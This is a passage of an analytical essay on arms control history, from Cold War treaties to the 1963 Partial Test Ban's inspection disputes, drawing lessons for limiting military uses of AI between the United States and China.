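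## Do rivals give up only the weapons they do not want?

The nuclear rule of 2024 did not require the United States or China to change any plan it had admitted to. Critics of arms control think this is typical of the agreements rivals sign. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control had never worked and never could. According to his *arms control paradox*, the more reason states have to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Sibylle Bauer, who disagrees with him, sums up the view as "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible".

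Gray argues that a government that expects a war will not sign away weapons that would help it win, and that once the political quarrel fades, it needs fewer weapons with or without a treaty. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that America's opponents ignore treaties when they become inconvenient and use them to hold back American programmes. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the argument to China. He thinks Beijing is building nuclear weapons to gain power at America's expense and is unlikely to bargain them away for the sake of stability.

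The paradox is hard to test, because its defenders can treat any successful treaty as proof that relations were already good enough. A fair test needs evidence about relations that is independent of the treaty. In May 1972 President Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. Less than three weeks later he signed a treaty in Moscow limiting missile defences. Both governments wanted better relations by then, but they were still rivals by any ordinary standard. Gray's paradox is plausible as a tendency, but not as a rule without exceptions.

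### Why good compliance proves little

Another sceptical argument starts from the opposite observation, that states usually keep their treaties. By the 1990s some scholars had concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters and that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that this record of compliance may only reflect which treaties states choose to sign.

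They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She finds no more concert mistakes in her own district than in one that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect somebody to break. Because of this *selection effect*, the treaties that exist are not a fair sample of those that states could have signed, so high compliance with them is little evidence of whether states would keep harder ones.

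Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent will hold if a breach suspends the treaty for two periods. No cut deeper than about 37 per cent would hold, even if a single breach ended the treaty permanently.

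On their account, much of nuclear arms control was shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none. Its 1979 successor cut launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. An agreement can therefore set detailed numerical limits and still require very little, so a numerical limit is not always more ambitious than a bright line.

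Deeper rules can also work if breaking them is expensive. For more than two decades, tanker crews largely ignored international limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea. After 1978 a new agreement required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied, although the tanks were costly and reduced cargo space. Port officials could bar or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day in detention cost its owner about $20,000.

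Dodge says that rivals cheat, and Downs and colleagues say that states mostly comply because treaties ask for little. Both claims can be true, since in each case a state does what suits it, but they have different implications for minimal agreements. If Dodge is right, a rival would break even a simple ban once it became inconvenient. A ban without enforcement will probably survive if Downs and colleagues are right, but mainly because it forbids something that states have little desire to do.

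### Antarctica, space and the seabed

Three Cold War treaties that banned weapons from whole regions seem to support the sceptics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts at arms control since ancient times and conclude that bans on expanding war into new places have lasted only where the line was clear and the military value was low.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, though soldiers may still carry supplies for scientists. Antarctica had some military value. The US Navy had sent more than 4,000 men there in 1946 and 1947, partly to practise operating in extreme cold, and in 1952 an Argentine naval party fired over the heads of a British one. But no government expected to win or lose a major war there, so the parties gave up only a training ground and the option of defending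 their territorial claims with troops. They also let each other inspect any station at any time. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe hardly arose, because inspecting an Antarctic station revealed nothing that would help a rival attack Moscow or Washington.

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the moon. States may still use spy satellites, put ordinary weapons in orbit and fire nuclear missiles through space. A bomb in orbit looked worse than a missile in a silo because it would pass over its target only at certain times and would be harder to maintain and control. The United States had announced in 1962 that it had no programme to put such weapons in orbit.

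The Soviet Union did want something close to the banned weapon. In the 1960s it tested a missile that sent its warhead along an orbital path and brought it down before it completed an orbit. American officials accepted in 1967 that this did not break the treaty, so the ban did not cover a system that one party saw as militarily useful. Moscow kept the system in service until the early 1980s.

The bargaining over the Seabed Treaty of 1971 shows even more clearly how rivals give up only what they do not want. The treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. A nuclear installation there would have been large and elaborate, and the United States and the Soviet Union already had missile submarines, which could move. The Soviet Union first proposed to ban all military use of the seabed and open every installation to inspection. But the United States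 had sensors on the ocean floor that listened for Soviet submarines, and it refused to give them up or let Soviet inspectors near them. The two governments dropped the terms that would have required a sacrifice and signed the rest. Each party checks compliance by its own observation.

Compliance with these bans has been good, but they asked for so little that this is weak evidence about harder agreements.

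### Battleships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty asked for more.

| Treaty | What the parties gave up | How they checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Dozens of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including about 30 American ones built or under construction | No inspections; shipyards were hard to hide | Japan gave notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
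| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences; each side could keep 200 interceptors, reduced to 100 in 1974 | Satellites and other national technical means | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2,692 missiles: 846 American and 1,846 Soviet | On-site inspections, some at short notice, and a permanent watch at one missile plant in each country | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |

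The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the American, British and Japanese navies scrap 66 capital ships. Of the 30 American ships on his list, 15 were old and 15 were under construction. The final treaty fixed the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. Most admirals at the time saw these ships as the main measure of naval power. Congress might well have refused to pay for all the new American ships anyway, so the United States probably gave up less than the list suggests, but it still gave up a good deal.

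The parties also cheated. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, and that a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. They also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice its announced weight, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed. The limits on the number of capital ships largely held for 14 years. Competition moved to cruisers and other smaller ships, whose numbers were unlimited until another treaty covered them in 1930. By the mid-1930s Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet than America's.

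The ABM Treaty is a less convincing counterexample. The United States had considered up to 12 defensive sites, but it completed only one and shut it within months. Missile defences of that period would probably have failed against a large attack, so Washington gave up something it already doubted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the negotiations to argue that governments pursue disarmament, stability and their own advantage at the same time. If so, a government that is willing to sign a treaty may still be competing.

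Dodge objects that the ABM Treaty failed even at its main purpose. American officials had expected that if neither side built defences, Moscow would need fewer missiles. Instead, the Soviet Union greatly increased its warheads in the following years. The United States later left the treaty, citing missiles from North Korea and Iran, and soon signed a new agreement with Russia to reduce strategic weapons. These facts count against the theory behind the treaty, but both governments still gave something up under it. They accepted a limit on defences for 30 years, and for most of that time they had the means to build a large programme.

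The INF Treaty is the best counterexample. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and both countries destroyed missiles they had deployed at great expense and regarded as useful. They also accepted inspectors at their own bases. Downs and colleagues accept that the cuts look deep but suspect that they were not, because the Soviet political system that had built the missiles was about to disappear. Their warning about measuring depth is fair, but neither government knew in December 1987 that the Soviet system was about to disappear, and Soviet generals still had to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did.

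Gray could reply that the treaty became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, and that it collapsed once Russia and the United States became hostile again. The timing supports him, since Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in 1983, when relations were at their worst. Still, two rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other agreed to limit the quantity of something they both cared about and to allow intrusive inspections. This refutes the general claim that rivals can agree only on bright lines, but not the narrower claim about AI.

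### When a costless ban is worth having

A ban that requires no sacrifice may also be more useful than Downs and colleagues' measure of depth suggests. They propose to estimate what states would have done without a treaty from what those states were doing when they signed it, or from the trend in the years before. If nobody has built the weapon yet, both methods give a depth of zero, even though the ban is meant to stop states that might build it later.

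States can ban a weapon before anyone has an interest in keeping it. Once an armed force has a weapon, officers build careers on it and companies want to keep making it. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think a weapon is easier to ban if armed forces do not yet depend on it. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Many countries could build such lasers and would probably find some use for them, but no armed force has fielded any. The ban was also easier to accept because it still allowed lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

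A ban can also reduce the fear that the other side will move first. Suppose a weapon costs 5 to deploy and is useful only if the rival has it too, but a country without it loses 20 if its rival has it. A government will deploy the weapon if it thinks its rival is more than 25 per cent likely to do so. If each government puts that chance at 30 per cent, both will build a weapon that neither wanted. A ban that lowers both estimates to 10 per cent saves each of them 5. The ban can do this only if each government has some reason to believe that the other will comply, such as a good chance of detecting a breach.

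The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is now a test of both arguments. In February 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon that it could put in orbit to destroy satellites. They later linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia had launched in 2022, but did not claim that the satellite carried a warhead. President Putin said Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained.

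If the American claims are right, the banned weapon has become more useful to Russia. In 1967 the obvious targets were cities and bases on the ground, which missiles could hit more easily than weapons in orbit could. Today the American armed forces rely on many satellites, and one nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many of them at once. Russia depends less on satellites, so it would lose less. The ban may therefore now forbid a weapon that Moscow wants, although Moscow gave up little when it signed.

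The treaty does seem to have kept nuclear weapons out of orbit for decades, as no country is known to have put one there. But no government had to overrule supporters of an existing orbital bomber force. The treaty also gives other governments an agreed rule to cite, which probably explains why Russia denies the programme instead of defending it. It does little to calm fears now that there is a motive to cheat. It does not forbid countries to develop the weapon on the ground, and it gives no right to look inside a satellite before launch, so an American president who suspected Russia would have to rely on spies.

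The nuclear rule of 2024 may be useful in the same way, by discouraging officers in both countries from proposing automated launch systems. The military understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 comes too late to do the same for conventional war. The Pentagon is already setting up a command for autonomous warfare, and its staff will have strong reasons to oppose a strict reading of the understanding.

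### Which uses of AI could states restrain?

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on how much states want a limit and how practical the limit is. States want a limit more if the weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less if the weapon is useful in war. Usefulness usually matters most. States have mostly given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are uniquely powerful.

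A limit is practical if its terms are clear, armed forces can follow it, the parties can see breaches, and few countries have to agree. Complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before both world wars, for example, governments tried to make submarines warn merchant ships before sinking them. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, so the rule collapsed. The legal form of an agreement seems to matter little. Scharre and Lamberth, like Schelling, think fear of retaliation does the most to restrain armies in war.

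Inferring that a weapon had little value because states gave it up risks circular reasoning. Scharre and Lamberth partly avoid this by pointing out that gas does have military value, since even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. They therefore conclude, more moderately than the sceptics, that states have sometimes restricted useful weapons, but rarely ones that promised a decisive advantage.

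Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is unrealistic. "No AI" is much less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for tasks as ordinary as predicting when a truck will need repairs. AI is also changing fast, and rules that depend on technical details tend not to cover later developments. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but the wording did not cover the cylinders from which Germany released chlorine in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest banning particular uses of AI and defining them by their purpose where possible, as states did with blinding lasers.

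Software adds a further problem, because a weapon that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that does not. An army could also pass an inspection and then install different software. Governments could instead regulate what outsiders can see. If they fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. This would be much easier to check than a ban on only the autonomous ones. But armies would have to give up a weapon they now use in large numbers, so such a ban is probably less realistic than it was in 2022.

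Rules for autonomous ships look more promising because other countries can see how such a ship behaves near their own vessels, whatever software it runs. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), a later version of the study, proposes an agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. It describes this as "low-hanging fruit" that could build habits of cooperation. Rival navies would give up little by accepting such an agreement, since they don't want their ships to start a war by accident, but it would regulate behaviour in some detail and so would not be a bright line.

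According to both versions of the study, a rival probably could not see whether the other side was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command. Washington and Beijing agreed on such a limit anyway, which suggests that they cared more about how little they had to give up than about being able to check compliance.

The later version puts more emphasis on large-scale computing, because the most capable models require thousands of specialised chips and governments can control who gets them. But the main example is the American export controls of October 2022, which were meant to keep such chips from China. These controls restrict a rival without its consent, so they don't show whether rivals can agree. They also work best before a model exists. Once a developer releases a trained model or someone steals it, others can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train.

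### When did rivals accept a real cost?

The naval powers of 1922 accepted real losses partly because they wanted to avoid an expensive arms race that might leave none of them better off. Governments paid for their warships, so they saved money as soon as they stopped building. In AI, private companies pay for most of the race, and governments hope to gain tax revenue and economic growth from it. Trump also has less reason to stop because he believes the United States is well ahead.

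It also helped that the parties kept other ways to defend themselves. After the INF Treaty, both countries still had long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets. The Washington treaty left navies free to build submarines. An army that gave up one kind of autonomous drone would have similar alternatives, but a country that stopped developing its most advanced AI models would not if its government believed those models would decide the whole competition.

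States accepted some of these losses because their rivals also gave something up, though not always the same kind of thing. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet, while the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States did, but the American missiles destroyed in return could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. In a comparable bargain on AI, the United States might loosen its chip controls in exchange for Chinese limits that inspectors could check. Xi has asked for looser controls and Bessent has said the controls will stay, so this trade is possible in principle but not on offer.

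The Cold War treaties also needed the consent of only two governments. This is the condition AI comes closest to meeting, because the United States and China lead the field by a wide margin. But the INF Treaty came under strain partly because China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. In AI, models that anyone can download could let other countries catch up much more cheaply. In *No Losers*, George Perkovich blames the decline of nuclear arms control on contests among several powers, new technologies and domestic politics that punish compromise. All of these would also make it harder for Washington and Beijing to accept a limit on AI that required a major sacrifice, even if each trusted the other to keep it.

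## How did a comprehensive nuclear test ban become a partial one in 1963?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited something its parties were doing regularly, unlike the bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the seabed. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a commentary on 65 declassified American documents, Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 atmospheric nuclear explosions by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

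Designers needed tests to find out whether a new weapon worked and how large its yield was, meaning how much energy the explosion released. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. Designers put much of their effort into making warheads lighter without reducing the yield. The armed forces also wanted to know whether their missile silos would survive a nearby explosion.

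In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, called Bravo, yielded 15,000 kilotons, though its designers had expected about 8,000. Its fallout endangered human life over some 5,000 square miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. People also learned that radioactive strontium was getting into milk. American support for a test ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. President Eisenhower told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a pause in testing would help change that.

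### What could instruments detect?

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited the other nuclear powers to do the same. Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out how to check compliance with a ban, and experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer.

An explosion in the air sends out sound waves and a radio pulse, and the wind carries its debris across borders, where aircraft can collect it. An explosion deep underground may release no debris. Distant instruments then pick up only seismic waves, which can look much like those of a small earthquake.

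The experts concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to 1 kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order a visit to the site of a suspicious tremor. Their report still encouraged the three governments enough to open talks on a permanent ban on 31 October 1958 and suspend testing during them.

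Within weeks, new data from American underground tests seemed to show that the experts had been too optimistic. US officials now thought the system could reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. He said inspectors had almost no chance of catching a series of tests below 5 kilotons unless they visited the site of every such tremor.

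A tester might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. In theory, this could reduce the signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. But even a 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavern of about a million cubic metres, and several of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anyone would dig one.

The figures for small earthquakes turned out to be far too high. Soviet scientists had said so at the time, and some American scientists had doubts too. But Burr and Montford report that the US Air Force analysis was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. During that time, the United States used the analysis to justify a large number of inspections.

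### A near agreement and a return to testing

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only the tests that the monitoring system could identify. The ban would cover underground explosions above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted in March, on condition that both sides also suspended smaller underground tests while their scientists studied how to detect them. Eisenhower agreed to a short suspension. The three leaders planned to settle its length and the number of inspections in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

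The suspension of testing lasted another year, though neither side could be sure the other was keeping to it. In April 1961 the CIA's director told President Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence noticed a small Soviet test. A scientific panel later found no evidence of secret Soviet testing but could not rule it out.

On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in the atmosphere. American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, and the first took place on 15 September. American tests in the atmosphere followed in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of 50,000 kilotons, the largest ever exploded.

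### The quarrel over inspections

In 1960 the United States wanted to inspect 20 per cent of the unidentified seismic events above the threshold, or about 20 a year, which implies roughly 100 such events a year. Suppose a government hid five tests among those 100, and inspectors chose sites at random and recognised any test site they visited. They would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one test with 20 inspections, but only a 14 per cent chance with three.

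Fewer earthquakes would make each inspection more useful. In a hypothetical case with only 40 unidentified events, eight inspections would give a 69 per cent chance of visiting the site of a secret test, five would give 51 per cent and three would give 34 per cent. In 1962 an American research programme called Vela found that the Soviet Union had fewer tremors that could be mistaken for tests than officials had thought, so the United States could ask for fewer inspections without making cheating much safer. But some American scientists feared that inspectors might visit the right place and fail to recognise it.

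| Date | What the United States and Britain asked for each year | What the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | Some inspections; the August 1962 draft left the number open | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections in principle | None |

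The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, keener on an agreement. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, though Dean denied saying so. Khrushchev may well have thought he was meeting the American terms, but he then learned that the Americans wanted at least eight.

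Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to accept five inspections, but Soviet diplomats would not discuss any number above three. By March the public American figure was seven. *Towards a Test Ban*, a commentary in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, took this as a tacit admission that a treaty needed very few inspections. The same month Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

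Khrushchev worried about spying, with some reason. Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer passing military secrets to the West. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

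The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. Khrushchev was willing to accept a few automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", and to let foreigners help run them. But American officials did not believe these stations could distinguish a test from an earthquake without visits to the site. So even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, they would still have had to bargain over what inspectors could do.

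### Ten days in Moscow

A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water avoided the quarrel. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban as early as April 1959, but Khrushchev called it a "dishonest deal". Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a limited ban again in September 1961 and August 1962. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed its own version, which added an indefinite, uninspected suspension of underground tests, and the West refused. The two sides turned down a simple ban for four years, although each could have checked most of it from outside the other's territory. Each still hoped for something better, or did not want to be the one that gave up on a full ban.

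On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev later told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to *328. Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

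Khrushchev replied in East Berlin on 2 July, accusing the West of wanting inspections so that it could spy. He offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The US Office of the Historian's *220. Memorandum for the Record, August 21* records that a partial ban got considerably more serious attention after this offer.

The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. Khrushchev said at once that he would allow no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing. Harriman reported in a telegram that they had put on record their preference for a comprehensive ban but would accept a ban covering three environments "as a first step" (quoted in Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*). Khrushchev also wanted a comprehensive ban, but only one that relied on black boxes,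 without inspections (Office of the Historian's *197. Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*).

The negotiators finished the text in ten days. They spent much of that time on other matters, such as Khrushchev's wish for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, which the West put off. The Americans wanted to allow nuclear explosions for civilian work such as digging canals, but they soon dropped the idea, so the ban had no exception that a government could use to disguise a weapons test. The Americans also insisted on a right to withdraw, mainly because the Senate would demand one. A party may leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk.

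Both governments had other reasons to settle. The Kennedy administration hoped the treaty would put pressure on China, which was about to test its first bomb. The Soviet Union was quarreling bitterly with China, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese. China and France refused to sign.

### Why the line fell where it did

The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It does not provide for inspections, so each party relies on its national technical means to check compliance. According to the summary *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, governments may still test underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves their territory.

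The three powers broadly banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out the rest. The ban went slightly further than this in space, since the experts of 1958 had found no practical way to detect tests more than 50 kilometres up, and in August 1963 American officials were still planning satellites to detect them. But the treaty permits underground explosions of any size, although American scientists had accepted since 1960 that they could identify the large ones.

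A line based strictly on detection would have looked like the American proposal of 1960, with a limit at magnitude 4.75 that was revised whenever seismology improved. The 1963 line was cruder, but it needed no number. It also addressed the public's main worry, fallout, because a well-contained underground test releases very little of it. A partial ban would have been harder to win support for if people had mainly objected to the arms race. The rule on debris owes more to the concern about fallout than to verification.

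### The price of ratification

The treaty needed two-thirds of the votes in the Senate, and the Kennedy administration believed it would lose if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, testified against it. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that American superiority depended on "an energetic test program in all environments". In August they agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, known as safeguards:

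- an aggressive programme of underground tests;
- strong weapons laboratories that would keep improving the technology;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere if national security required it;
- better means of monitoring other countries' nuclear activities.

Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's advisers, later called this a "high price". The third safeguard alone, which kept ships, aircraft and test sites ready, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993.

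The treaty had military drawbacks for both countries. The Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons, which the United States could no longer test in the open air. The physicist Edward Teller, who had led one of the American weapons laboratories, told senators that the treaty was a step away from safety and possibly towards war. Many Soviet weapons experts objected that a partial ban would favour the United States, which had carried out 89 underground tests by 1962, compared with the Soviet Union's two. But both countries had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they needed such tests less than usual when they gave them up.

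The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It would have failed if 15 of its supporters had voted against it.

### Was a comprehensive ban within reach?

The US arms control agency later blamed verification. According to its declassified account in LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a comprehensive treaty was impossible in 1963 because the United States thought some inspections were necessary and the Soviet Union thought its opponents could rely on their own instruments. A more suspicious reading is that the two governments, which had come within two inspections of each other, could have compromised but didn't because both wanted to keep testing.

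Historians disagree about how much Eisenhower wanted a ban. Stephen Ambrose thought it had become the main goal of his presidency by 1960, while John Lewis Gaddis described the American record of the 1950s as a series of embarrassing reversals. Macmillan, who had taken part, told Kennedy that an American obsession with the "big hole", the cavern in which a test might be hidden, was to blame for the failure in 1960.

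The evidence mostly suggests that Kennedy was not looking for an excuse to keep testing. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised him in 1962 that a comprehensive ban would probably benefit the United States, because it would slow both countries down while America was ahead. McNamara also thought the country would be in more danger without a test ban than with one. Kennedy cut the number of inspections he would accept from 12 to five despite opposition from the Joint Chiefs and from conservatives in both parties, which he would have had little reason to do if he had wanted such an excuse.

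Khrushchev is harder to judge, because the documents that Burr and Montford collected are American and mostly record what US officials guessed about him. He had reasons to prefer a comprehensive ban. It would have saved him the cost of testing and stopped underground tests, at which the Americans were better. But in 1963 he offered one only on terms he knew the West would refuse, so he risked nothing by offering it, whether or not he was sincere. A team of American scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had probably begun preparing its 1961 tests before the Geneva talks resumed that March.

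Burr and Montford think that other problems would have prevented an agreement even if the two sides had compromised on the number of inspections. The politics of ratification support this view. The Chiefs' first condition was that testing continue, which no comprehensive ban could have met. They would probably have testified against such a treaty, and it is hard to see how Kennedy could then have kept enough of his 80 votes. The wish to keep testing was therefore a serious obstacle in Washington, but it came mainly from the armed forces and the weapons laboratories. The dispute over inspections was also real, and it gave opponents of a ban a respectable argument.

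The better opportunity may have been the spring of 1960, when both sides had accepted a ban on all but small underground tests and a suspension of the small ones. They were much further apart on inspections then, with the United States wanting 20 and the Soviet Union three, but the American figure was based partly on an overestimate of the number of earthquakes.

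## Was the 1963 treaty a step toward ending nuclear tests or a replacement for it?

The American and British negotiators in Moscow accepted a partial test ban "as a first step". The next treaty to limit nuclear tests came 11 years later. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force.

### Where and how often they tested

The table gives yearly averages calculated from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. The averages exclude 1963 because the three governments signed the treaty in August of that year.

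| Period | US tests per year | Soviet or Russian tests per year | Share held underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–62 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 19% (US 33%, Soviet Union 1%) |
| 1964–73 | 38.9 | 17.4 | 100% |
| 1974–83 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 100% |
| 1984–93 | 11.0 | 8.4 | 100% |

In the decade after the treaty, American tests became more frequent and Soviet tests less frequent. Their combined average rose from 49 tests a year to 56, but the earlier average includes 1959 and 1960, when neither country tested. Without those years it would be 61. So the treaty changed where the two countries tested much more than how often. They had conducted 521 tests by the end of 1962, and from 1964 until they stopped they conducted another 1,177, all underground.

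The treaty required a bigger change from the Soviet Union than from the United States. In 1962 the United States held 57 of its 96 tests underground, while the Soviet Union held one of its 79. The Soviet Union held no tests in 1963 and nine in 1964, and did not reach 24 a year until 1972. Some pause was likely after so many tests, but the slow recovery fits the complaint of Soviet weapons experts that a partial ban favoured the side with more underground experience.

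France and China refused to sign the treaty. France held 46 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1974, and China held 23, the last in 1980. Both then tested only underground until 1996. The treaty bound neither country, so at most it influenced them slowly, by example.

Israel and South Africa, which had both joined the treaty, may also have breached it in 1979. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes strong evidence that Israel, working with South Africa, exploded a weapon in the atmosphere that year. No government has officially concluded that a test took place.

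### What happened to fallout

The average person's yearly radiation dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell below 0.006 in the 1990s, a drop of about 95 per cent, according to estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, by the UN's scientific committee on radiation. An earlier, rougher estimate by the committee put most of the fall before 1980, while China was still testing in the atmosphere. Such an early fall is plausible because the years with the largest total explosive yield were 1962, 1961, 1958 and 1954, all before the treaty.

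Underground tests added little to the radiation dose, although the United Nations notes that a test can release a good deal of debris if it vents to the surface.

The treaty was not the only cause of the drop in fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union had finished their last big atmospheric series in 1962, so fallout would have declined for a while anyway. The treaty probably prevented the next series. The two countries had stopped testing without a treaty in 1958, and that pause lasted less than three years.

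### Later treaties and their causes

People who see the treaty as a step toward ending nuclear tests cite the agreements that came after it. Foreign Policy In Focus' *from the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* treats the main nuclear agreements of the next three decades as successors to the 1963 treaty. It credits them, along with unilateral cuts and popular pressure, with reducing the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,500. But the order of these agreements doesn't show that the 1963 treaty led to the later ones.

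The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Its preamble repeats the 1963 treaty's aim of ending all nuclear tests, which clearly links the two on paper. But the United States and the Soviet Union had their own strong reason to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, and China's first test in October 1964 must have strengthened it. So they might well have wanted the 1968 treaty even without the 1963 one. The 1968 treaty also placed no limit on their own tests.

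The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had left out. It capped them at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its subject follows from the 1963 treaty, but the improvement in relations that had produced the missile treaties of 1972 could explain its timing at least as well.

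The two governments began to observe the limit on 31 March 1976. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) records that the United States held a series of high-yield tests that same month, so the weapons laboratories evidently used the time they had left. The treaty then waited until December 1990 to enter into force. During the Reagan administration it was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

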